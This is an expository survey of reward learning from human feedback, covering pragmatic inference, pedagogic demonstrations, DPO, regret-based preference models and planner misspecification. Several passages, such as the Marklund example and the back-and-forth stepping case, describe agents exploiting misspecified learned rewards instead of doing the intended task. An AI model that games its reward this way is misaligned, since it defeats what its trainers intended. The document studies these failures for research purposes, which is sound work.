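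Suppose it is equally likely that everyone passed and that only some did, and the speaker can say "some" or "all" with equal ease. "All" makes the literal listener certain that everyone passed. "Some" is true in both cases, so the literal listener gives each a probability of one half. If everyone passed and β = 1, the speaker says "all" with probability 1 / (1 + 1/2), or two-thirds, and "some" with probability one-third. If only some passed, "all" is false and the speaker always says "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75 percent. With β = 4, the speaker says "some" only 6 percent of the time when everyone passed, and the pragmatic listener's probability for "not all" rises to 94 percent.

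We can also get this result from shortfalls. If everyone passed, "all" scores log 1 = 0 and "some" scores log ½ = −0.69, so "some" has a shortfall of 0.69. If only some passed, "some" is the best utterance, so its shortfall is 0. The shortfalls alone give odds of 2^β to 1 for "not all", while the exact normalizer gives 2^β + 1 to 1. At β = 4 these are 16 to 1 and 17 to 1, so nearly all the evidence comes from the fact that the speaker could have said "all" if everyone had passed.

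Frank and Goodman tested the model with sets of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so a listener who hears "blue" should lean toward the blue square. If β = 1 and the objects are equally likely beforehand, the model favors the blue square by 60 percent to 40. One group of participants bet on which word a speaker would use, and another bet on which object a speaker meant. A third group, who were told only that the speaker had used an unknown word, supplied the prior. The model's predictions correlated with the bets at 0.98 for words and 0.99 for objects. Some predictions were easy because a word like "green" fits only one object. Without the predictions of 0 and 100 percent, the correlation for objects was 0.87.

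The model can have more layers, such as speakers who plan for pragmatic listeners. But Scontras and colleagues report that adding layers has a similar effect to increasing β, so experiments can't easily tell the two apart.

### When the better alternative did not exist

Now suppose the teacher is filling in a form that offers only "some" and "none". She ticks "some" in both states, so her answer doesn't show which is true, and the correct probability of "not all" is 50 percent. A reader who thinks she could have ticked "all" still gets 75 percent, or 94 percent with β = 4. The excess over 50 percent comes entirely from an option the form did not offer, and it grows when the reader assumes a more careful speaker.

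A speaker may be unable to say something stronger because they lack the knowledge, just as they may lack the word. A teacher who has marked only half the exams can't honestly say that everyone passed. Scontras and colleagues describe an extension of the model in which a listener who knows this draws a weaker conclusion from "some". *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) points out that the topic of conversation matters too. If a colleague had asked only whether anyone passed, "some" would be a complete answer and need not suggest that anyone failed.

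A reader who is unsure whether the form had a box for "all" should be less confident that "some" means "not all". If the chance that it had one is one half, a teacher whose students all passed ticks "some" with probability ½ · 1/3 + ½ · 1 = 2/3 at β = 1, and the probability of "not all" drops to 60 percent. Raising β can never take it above 67 percent, because half the time the teacher had no box for "all" to tick.

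Adding alternatives also changes the inference. If the speaker can say "some but not all" without a penalty for the extra words, she will often prefer that phrase when it is true. At β = 1, she then says plain "some" with a probability of one-third in both states, so hearing it no longer suggests "not all." Linguists call this the *symmetry problem*. One solution is to penalize the extra words. With a penalty of 1 for the longer phrase, the probability of "not all" after hearing "some" is 63 percent. Another solution is to exclude alternatives that are more complex than what the speaker said.

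Scontras and colleagues regard the choice of alternatives as an open problem, and real listeners don't seem to treat all stronger words as equally available. In an experiment that Hu and colleagues review, everyone took "sometimes" to imply "not always", but only 4 percent took "ugly" to imply "not hideous". Hu and colleagues used language models to estimate how strongly people would expect the stronger word. Across 148 pairs of words, people drew the inference more often when this estimate was higher. The pattern was robust only when the researchers grouped words with similar meanings, which suggests that listeners think of a stronger idea rather than one particular word.

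### Showing and doing

*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that a literal listener has no useful role in Grice's account, and that a speaker who plans for one is naive rather than pragmatic. This objection is weaker when the listener is a robot, because most reward-learning methods do interpret people literally. They assume that someone demonstrating a task is just trying to do it well. But a person who knows that the robot is learning may be *pedagogic*, choosing the demonstration that best informs the robot even if a different one would score higher.

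Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study they first presented in 2016, model such a person with the speaker's rule from above:

P(demonstration | θ) is proportional to L(θ | demonstration)^β

L is now the belief of an observer who thinks the person is just doing the task. The best demonstration is the one that would make this observer most confident in the true θ.

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues had people walk to one of three possible goals on a grid, telling some to reach the goal and others to show a partner where it was. Those told to show the goal took a path that would have made little sense for the other goals in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those told only to reach it. In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points. People who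 were showing walked over a greater variety of safe colours and sometimes went in loops, returning to squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not account for teaching, recovered the rewards more accurately from the paths of people who were showing, even though those paths would look aimless to someone who judged them only by efficiency.

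Robots can use the same principle to make their own movements easier to read. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa modelled a person who watches a robot arm and guesses what it is reaching for. Let C be the cost of the path so far, V(G) the lowest possible cost of continuing from here to goal G, and V₀(G) the lowest possible cost of reaching G from the start. The observer's belief is then

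P(G | path so far) is proportional to P(G) · exp(−[C + V(G) − V₀(G)])

The part in brackets is the shortfall under goal G if the arm wastes nothing from now on.

Suppose the arm starts at (0, 0), cost is distance, and two cups stand 5 units away, the first at (3, 4) and the second at (0, 5). If the arm heads straight for the first cup, it reaches (1.5, 2) after 2.5 units. The shortfall is then 0 for the first cup and 0.85 for the second, so an observer with equal priors assigns the first cup a probability of 70 percent. If the arm instead swings outward to (2, 1.5), also after 2.5 units, the shortfalls are 0.19 and 1.53, and the probability is 79 percent. It is higher because the outward swing is slightly less efficient for reaching the first cup but much less efficient for reaching the second.

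Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that praise and scolding work best when learners treat them as information about the value of an action, not as rewards to maximize. They imagine a student whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences, and who keeps writing them after the mentor has stopped reading his work. A student who only wanted praise would have no reason to continue. Machines that try to maximize the rewards people give them have often unlearned their earlier training or picked up behaviour the trainers never intended.

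### Is it safer to take people literally?

A robot that assumes people are teaching it can learn more from each demonstration, but it will misread people who aren't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines whether a robot does more harm by taking a teacher literally or by looking for lessons in the behaviour of someone who is just doing the task.

In one example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's fine. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. A *literal robot*, which assumes that people are literal, sees someone on the pavement and gives "forbidden" a probability of two-thirds. A *pedagogic robot*, which assumes that people are pedagogic, gives it a probability of one, because a pedagogic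 person would have taken the grass if it were allowed. In the same way, someone who hears "some" infers that the speaker would have said "all" if it were true.

Milli and Dragan analyse this as a *common-payoff game*, in which the person and the robot always receive the same payoff. The payoff could be the reward the robot goes on to earn or the accuracy of its inference. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the literal and pedagogic robot, and U the payoff of a pair. The theorem is

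U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best possible partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because the pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as the literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

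We can put numbers on the grass example. Suppose both states are equally likely, and the robot must decide whether to cross the lawn. Crossing earns 3 if grass is allowed and loses 1 if it is forbidden, and going around earns 0. Both robots cross if they saw the person on the grass. If they saw the person on the pavement, the literal robot still crosses, because 3 · 1/3 − 1 · 2/3 is positive, and the pedagogic robot goes around. The average payoffs are:

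| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |

The literal robot has the better worst case, 1 against 0.75, and the theorem guarantees this in every such game. That doesn't mean a robot should be literal. In this example, the pedagogic robot earns more on average if more than a third of people are pedagogic, because a robot that takes a pedagogic person literally earns 0.5 less than it would with the right assumption, while the opposite mistake loses it only 0.25.

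The theorem also assumes that each robot responds perfectly to its model of the person, and that the person fits one of the two types exactly. Real people may fit neither, so Milli and Dragan ran both robots on the data from the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot guessed which of the eight possible reward functions a participant was working with. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching.

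The literal robot was also more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, which contradicts the first inequality. Milli and Dragan conclude from this that the robot should be literal whether or not the person is teaching, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot was more accurate when the researchers replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly, so it did worse with real people because they teach differently from the model.

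Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group did not teach. The literal model fit 89.7 percent of the doing group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of the teaching group. Simulating this mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 percent and barely changed the literal robot's. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

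Milli and Dragan then gave the pedagogic robot a model of people who mix literal and pedagogic actions. This model predicted the participants' behaviour far better, but the robot's guesses about their goals did not improve. They prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another but infer goals worse. In their example, which has two goals and nine observations, the better predictor makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as the other model does, but it gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 under the other model (an exponent in the larger figure is misprinted in the paper).

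The example depends on a wrong prior, which treats the goals as equally common although one occurs twice as often. The second model's errors happen to compensate for this. The same thing can happen with a correct prior. A model might accurately predict how long people hesitate, which is the same for every goal, but mispredict the few choices that distinguish one goal from another.

### Preferences behind an instruction

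The wording of an instruction can reveal why a person wants something as well as what they want now. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the most expensive. Earlier methods identified the flight and then treated it like a demonstration, which doesn't show whether the customer likes JetBlue or expensive flights. The wording suggests a preference for JetBlue, because the customer could have said "the expensive flight" but didn't.

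Lin and colleagues model the speaker as a mixture:

P(u | θ) = w · P_action(u | θ) + (1 − w) · P_reward(u | θ)

P_action is the probability of the utterance if the speaker only wants the listener to pick the right flight this time. P_reward is its probability if the speaker is describing their general preferences. Suppose a customer who only wants this flight is equally likely to call it "JetBlue" or "expensive", while one describing their preferences has a 90 percent chance of naming the feature they care about. With w = ½, the probability of "the JetBlue flight" is 0.7 if the customer likes JetBlue and 0.3 if they like expensive flights. With equal priors, the phrase raises the system's probability that the customer likes JetBlue from 50 to 70 percent.

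Nobody can list every sentence a customer might have said, so Lin and colleagues normalized over a fixed set of short utterances that other people had used in a game. In the game, one player was assigned preferences over eight features of flights, and the other booked flights for them. Lin and colleagues then tested how often they could use the inferred preferences to pick the best of three new flights.

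| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flight only (w = 1) | 52.8% |
| Description only (w = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (w = ½) | 59.1% |
| Knowing three of the eight preferences exactly | 60.2% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Most of the improvement over the method that used only the chosen flights came from people's wording. The chosen flights became more useful over several rounds, because people kept mentioning the same strong preferences while each new choice revealed something about their other preferences. The test used the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813, so ordinary customers may be harder to understand.

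A demonstration can also clarify a vague instruction. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person says "Stay away" while guiding a robot arm past a table, a laptop and another person. A language model receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and must explain the difference. The shortest path is the best demonstration for someone who cares only about getting there, so a detour suggests another preference. In tests with six simulated preferences, the model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 percent of the time. When instructions were clear, using a language model to mark which objects mattered let the robot learn from up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a standard method. But the prompt supplies only one alternative path, so a detour that fits two preferences can stay ambiguous. *Masked IRL*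 instructs the model to return every interpretation in such cases.

Language models can also propose alternatives. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) used them to replace the hand-written lists of alternatives that most rational speech act models need. The proposed alternatives suited these models well, but the language models were less reliable at judging the alternatives' formal properties.

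*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) notes that evidence on how well language models understand implied meaning is mixed. Training can improve this understanding. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained small open models on examples they had generated of reasoning about what a speaker would have said if they had meant something else. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on three tests of implied meaning by 5.5 percentage points, to within one point of human scores on each test. The same training without the comparison to alternatives raised average accuracy by 3.0 points. On one of the tests, errors from reading a sentence too literally fell from 30 to 15, but the model drew unsupported conclusions as often as before. Park and colleagues conclude that a model must also check whether the alternatives it imagines fit the conversation.

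## Do people comparing two behaviours measure them against the best possible one?

With demonstrations, corrections and sentences, the robot has to guess what else the person could have done. A pairwise comparison seems to remove this problem, because the robot itself presents the two options, a and b. The normalizer then has only two terms, and the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley–Terry rule:

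P(a over b | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [R(a, θ) − R(b, θ)]))

With β = 1, a difference of 0 between the rewards gives a probability of 50 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. The robot seems to need neither an integral nor a planner, but it learns less from each answer. As Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a person who sees two bad behaviours can at most call them equal, and can't say that both are bad.

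### The sum that direct preference optimization cancels

Training a language model on comparisons involves another normalizer, which is easy to confuse with this one. In RLHF, developers usually fit a reward function to people's comparisons, then train the model to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, π and π_ref the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to an answer, and κ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this training problem:

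π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / κ) / Z(x)

Z(x) sums over every answer the model could write, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = κ · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + κ · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry rule depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the last term is the same for both and cancels. Developers can therefore train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. For example, suppose training has doubled the probability of the answer people preferred and halved that of the other. The two logarithms then differ by log 4, and with κ = 1 the formula gives an 80 percent probability that people choose the answer they did.

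Z(x) sums over what the model could write, while Z(θ) sums over the feedback a person could give. Z(θ) has only two terms here, and direct preference optimization keeps both. Cancelling Z(x) saves computation but doesn't change the assumptions about people.

### How the best behaviour comes back

People often compare short clips of a task, called segments. The robot knows which segments the person is choosing between, but it still has to assume how the person scores each one.

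Most systems use the *partial-return* model, in which the score is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the clip departs from the best possible behaviour. In a world without chance, they define the *regret* of a segment σ as

regret(σ) = V*(first state) − [rewards within σ + V*(last state)]

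V*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s. Regret is therefore how much less reward a trajectory earns by starting with the clip and then continuing perfectly, compared with the best possible trajectory from the same starting state. The probability of preferring one clip is still logistic, but it now depends on the difference in regret between the two clips.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the robot starts 3 steps from its goal, so V* is −3 at the start. One clip shows a step towards the goal and the other a step away from it. Both have a partial return of −1, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip 50 percent of the time. The step towards the goal leaves 2 steps to go, so its regret is −3 − (−1 − 2) = 0. The step away leaves 4, so its regret is −3 − (−1 − 4) = 2. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the step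 towards the goal 88 percent of the time.

V*(first state) cancels here because both clips start in the same place, but V*(last state) doesn't. To compute V*(last state), the robot has to work out the best behaviour under every hypothesis, which is the planning problem that comparisons seemed to avoid. Knox and colleagues reduce this computation by preparing a library of policies (rules for choosing actions) in advance and using roughly the best one in the library for each hypothesis.

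When clips start in different places, V*(first state) matters too. Knox and colleagues describe a car that speeds towards a brick wall and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit anything yet, while the second has the lower regret because it did as well as it could from a bad position.

When actions have uncertain results, the regret model defines an action's regret as V* minus the expected total reward from taking that action and behaving perfectly afterwards, so luck doesn't affect it. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it has positive regret if the ticket cost more than its expected winnings.

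### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret model determine which policies are best. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. These segments rank highest, which identifies the optimal actions in every state. The guarantee covers the best behaviour in that environment, but the recovered reward function could still be wrong in others.

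The partial-return model has no such guarantee, and they show this in three ways. In one, people follow the model without error, and the robot can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking, since its average is 0.5. If the win were 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. But in both cases people prefer a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss, so their choices don't show whether the robot should gamble. Under the regret model, people prefer the gamble when the win is 11, even in a clip where it loses.

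Errors would help the partial-return model here, because how often they occur depends on the size of the difference. But they may be too rare to help much. With β = 1, people would prefer the safe result to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 choices, and to a win of 9 about once in 8,100.

The second failure involves tasks that can take different numbers of steps. Adding 2 to the reward for every step, whether towards the goal or away from it, changes that reward from −1 to +1. A robot that maximizes the new reward will avoid the goal forever, yet the difference in partial return between two clips of the same length hasn't changed. Adding a constant to every whole trajectory was harmless in the garden example, but adding it to every step increases the return of longer trajectories more.

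The third failure concerns the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. It doesn't affect the partial return of a one-step clip, so comparing such clips can't reveal it.

### Which model fits people better?

Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid, where roads cost money, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 50 people's answers to 1,812 comparisons between pairs of clips. They scored each model's predictions of those answers using a loss, where lower is better. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. The regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of roughly 57 percent, against 54 percent for partial return. The regret model fits better, but both models leave most of the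 variation unexplained. Part of that was unavoidable, since people could also answer that the clips were equally good.

A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, which the partial-return model can't explain.

The two models performed more similarly when the aim was to learn a good policy. Both always produced near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with between 18 and 90. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the partial-return model, which performed worse than random driving without them. All the human data came from one small map whose rewards people had just learned, so the regret model's advantage could be smaller or larger in a task where people don't know what the best behaviour looks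 like.

### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains what a system learns if people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by partial return. The system fits a score to each step so that the sums over clips explain people's choices. Since those choices came from sums of negative regret, the system learns the negative regret of each action, known as the *optimal advantage*, and treats it as a reward.

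In the example, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2, so a robot that maximizes its total score heads straight for the goal, as it should. This works whenever the best action in every state scores exactly 0, because choosing such an action each time then gives the highest possible total. In a world without chance, the optimal advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with V* as the number assigned to each state. Using the optimal advantage as the reward also makes learning faster, because the robot learns immediately after each step whether it chose well.

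Comparisons of equally long clips determine the learned scores only up to an added constant. If the scores are 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5, so a robot can gain 1 each time it steps back and forth without ever reaching the goal. If the scores are too low, a robot that should keep working may end the task early because continuing would lower its total score.

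In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned scores as a reward and planning ahead with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the task ought to end and whether the best loop had a positive or negative total. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, moved the best score in each state closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem.

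Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, since a constant doesn't change which action is highest. But this assumes that people judge by regret. If they judge by partial return, every step in the example scores −1, so the scores don't favour either direction. A robot that plans ahead can do well in both cases, which is one argument for keeping the simpler model.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a much worse case in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They assume that people score a clip by its rewards plus the value they expect from its last state, and that the system learns a reward for each state, not for each action. If the system is designed for people who score by partial return and is trained only on one-step clips, it learns each state's value in place of its reward.

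Their example has a waiting state with a reward of 0, a preparation state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the waiting state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. If the learned reward for waiting is set to zero, the learned rewards are about 97 for preparation and 99 for the goal. The agent can stay in the preparation state indefinitely, so it collects a learned reward of about 97 per step there instead of going on to the goal and another long wait. Its true reward is −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

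The optimal advantage would have prevented this. It subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves, so staying in a valuable place earns nothing extra. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of value and reward can produce the same failure if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They expect similar failures in more complex environments but don't prove a general result.

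### Perfect behaviour, or the best this agent can do?

The regret model also assumes that people know what perfect behaviour would achieve. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot that leaves by the left edge will reappear on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. The grid doesn't actually wrap around, and if the robot interprets the preference as though the person knew this, it will infer that there must be something valuable on the left.

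Their alternative scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the rewards within it plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. The system learns the reward and this estimate separately, so the mistake about the grid ends up in the estimate. If people judge by partial return, the system can learn an estimate of zero. The drawback is that the system must learn a second unknown function. *SP3O* (2026) falls between partial return and regret, assuming only that people understand what would happen next under the policy they are judging.

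People's expectations of what an agent will do next also affect which answer will help it most. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) compares a short road along a cliff with a longer road inland. A perfect driver should take the cliff road. But if people prefer that road because they assume a perfect driver, and training produces an imperfect one, the car may go over the edge. The paper replaces V* in the regret model with the value of the policy that people believe the agent will follow.

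They argue that the right standard is the best policy that training could produce from the given pairs of clips under any possible labelling. This policy is perfect if the comparisons are unlimited and error-free and the agent can carry out any policy, but otherwise it may be worse. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky action leads to a second choice between winning 10 and losing 10. A perfect agent takes the risk and wins. But an agent that will still get the second choice wrong 60 percent of the time loses 2 on average by taking the risk, so people should steer it towards the safe action.

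Dandekar and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with a cliff, using an agent that sometimes moved at random. The simulated people assumed various rates of random movement when they compared trajectories.

| Actual rate of random moves | Average return if people assume perfect behaviour | Average return if people assume the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
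| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Assuming the actual rate of random moves helped the agents that made them more often, but hurt the one that moved at random 10 percent of the time. The gains were also small in a grid where the goal was worth 200 and the cliff −200. The experiment shows that perfect behaviour can be the wrong standard, but not that a more accurate belief always produces better training.

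A study with real people found that their beliefs about what an agent can do affect how they compare its behaviour. Some participants first watched a self-driving car drive well, and others watched it crash. They then compared pairs of clips, each showing a fast drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drive more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group), though the effect was small. A third group, who saw no video beforehand, didn't differ significantly from either. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about an agent's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour as training proceeds.

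### Teaching people to follow the model

Designers can try to get people to compare behaviours the way a model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, again with the delivery van.

Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their answers towards the corresponding model. Showing the numbers can't work in practice, because computing either one requires the reward function that the system is trying to learn. Teaching people to calculate the numbers themselves also worked, with ten people in each group. When people then moved to a different game, the answers of those trained on partial return still followed it, but training on regret had no detectable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret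 is harder to calculate. Training on regret also had less room to help, because the untrained group already followed regret more closely than the partial-return group followed partial return.

The easiest method was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers slightly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to direct attention to where the van ended up instead made people's answers fit the regret model more closely. The wording of a question can therefore change what a system learns, but not always in the direction the designer intends.

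### The simpler model and language models

Partial return still has advantages over regret. It needs no planner while the system learns the reward, and people find it easier to apply deliberately. For complete tasks, it may also make the same predictions as regret. If two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, V*(last state) is zero and V*(first state) cancels, so their regrets differ only by the difference in partial return.

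Language models are a similar case, because developers usually treat a whole answer as one step. The 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues shows that the standard training method then works the same way under either preference model. Under partial return, the learned function is a reward, and developers have to assume that later turns of the conversation don't count. Under regret, it is the optimal advantage, which already includes the effect of later turns. Training would differ between the two preference models if people compared parts of a long conversation or a long piece of work, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful there.

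Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied regret to steps within an answer in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They measured regret as the value of the best possible continuation minus the value of continuing as the model that wrote the answer would. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The comparisons were either synthetic or pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, so the results can't show whether people judge answers by regret.

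Training with the regret method usually gave better results than direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model judges the answers, the 4-billion-parameter model had a length-adjusted win rate of 55 percent with the regret method and 33 percent with direct preference optimization. The advantage over KTO, which learns from separate labels of good and bad answers, was much less consistent. KTO scored 52 percent on the same test and did better than the regret method at both model sizes tried on Arena-Hard, another test of answer quality.

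## How far does an error in the assumed optimum distort the inferred goal?

To compare a person's feedback with the best feedback possible, a robot uses a planner to estimate R*(θ), the best possible score under goal θ. The planner may return a good trajectory when a better one exists, or it may find the best trajectory in an inaccurate model of the world. In either case, the robot compares the person's feedback with the wrong score.

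### When the planner misses the best trajectory

Suppose the best trajectory the planner finds for θ scores ε(θ) less than the true best. If the robot uses that trajectory in place of the normalizer, the log-likelihood of a piece of feedback c becomes

β · [R(c, θ) − R*(θ) + ε(θ)] = −β · shortfall + β · ε(θ)

The feedback looks better than it was, by ε(θ). If the person gives K pieces of feedback on the same task, the robot makes this error K times, and the log odds of θ₁ over θ₂ shift by

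βK · [ε(θ₁) − ε(θ₂)]

If the planner underestimates the best possible score by the same amount under every goal, the errors cancel. If the amounts differ, the robot gives too much probability to the goal whose best score the planner underestimates most. In the garden, a planner that overlooked the shortcut across the beds would take the gravel path's score of 3 as the best available under goal 1, instead of 10. The gravel path would then have no shortfall under either goal, and the probability of goal 2 would drop from 99.9 to 50 percent.

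Much smaller errors also matter. With β = 5 and K = 3, as in some of Hoegerman and Losey's simulations, a difference of 0.2 between the planner's errors shifts the log odds by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20 and moves a robot from 50 to 95 percent confidence. With β = 25, the higher level they tested, the same difference multiplies the odds by about 3.3 million.

More feedback doesn't help, because this error, like the width error in the cup example, recurs every time. Suppose the person's feedback falls short of the best possible by 0.15 more, on average, under the wrong goal than under the right one, but the planner underestimates the best score by 0.2 more for the wrong goal than for the right one. The shortfall then looks 0.05 smaller under the wrong goal. With β = 5, each piece of feedback adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the log odds of the wrong goal, on average. Three pieces multiply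 its odds by about 2.1, and thirty multiply them by about 1,800.

Rerunning a randomized planner for every piece of feedback doesn't average out the errors either. A planner that searches among real trajectories can't find one better than the true best, but it can miss the best one, so on average it underestimates the best possible result. The underestimate is usually larger for goals that are hard to plan for, so a robot with a weak planner will tend to conclude that people have complicated goals.

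The robot can easily detect that its assumed optimum is too low if the person's feedback scores higher than the planner's supposed best. The shortfall is then negative and exp(−β · shortfall) is above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The robot can correct this by using the feedback's score as the best score for that goal, θ. It can also score the trajectories it planned for other goals under θ, since one of them may beat the one it planned for θ. After this repair, the remaining error under θ is at most the smallest true shortfall among the person's feedback. The check therefore works well with careful people, but the robot may never detect the error with careless people, whose feedback seldom reaches even a poor planner's level.

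A planner can also overestimate the best possible score. It may ignore obstacles or the arm's joint limits to save time, and then nobody could carry out its best trajectory. Noise has a similar effect. If a planner estimates the scores of 20 equally good trajectories with random errors of standard deviation 0.1 and reports the highest estimate, that estimate is too high by 0.19 on average. When the best score is overestimated, ε(θ) is negative, so the robot is biased against the goals whose best score it exaggerates most. With β = 5 and K = 3, an overestimate of 0.2 for the true goal alone cuts its odds by a factor of 20. No feedback can reveal this error by scoring above the supposed best, so the only hint is that even careful people always seem to fall short of it.

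### When the planner solves the wrong problem

Suppose a person can stop at a safe waypoint worth 1 or try for a goal worth θ, and a failed attempt earns nothing. The attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time, but the person believes it succeeds 90 percent of the time. If θ is 1.3, they try for the goal, because 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 is more than 1. A robot that assumes the person knows the true odds calculates that, if θ were 1.3, the attempt would be worth 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78, which is 0.22 less than the waypoint. Under that assumption, trying for the goal is the best choice only if θ is at least 1.67. If the robot infers that θ is 1.7, it will also try for the goal and earn 0.78 on average, when it could have earned 1 at the waypoint.

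A wrong discount factor causes the same kind of mistake. Suppose the waypoint is next to the person and a goal worth 2 is ten steps further on, with no risk of failure. A person whose discount factor is 0.9 values the goal at 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 and stops at the waypoint. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.98 calculates that such a goal would be worth 1.63 to them. Because they stopped, it infers that θ is probably below 1.22, the value at which the goal and the waypoint would tie.

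In both examples the person chose the best option according to their own model, but the robot inferred the wrong goal because it attributed a different model to them. The inference would have gone wrong in the same way if the person had been right and the robot mistaken. Researchers disagree about how large the resulting error can get.

### Can a tiny modelling error ruin the inference?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the gap between the person's actual behaviour and the robot's model of it. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the person's own choices, where p is the probability that the person makes a choice and q is the probability the model assigns to it. It is zero when p and q are equal for every choice.

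Their first theorem is pessimistic. Take any task with continuous actions, any model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the divergence, however small. There is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state and for every goal, but whose true goal is far from the one the robot infers. (The paper puts the squared error above half the largest squared distance between any two goals. That is impossible when the inferred goal lies in the middle of a one-dimensional range, and the construction guarantees only a quarter.)

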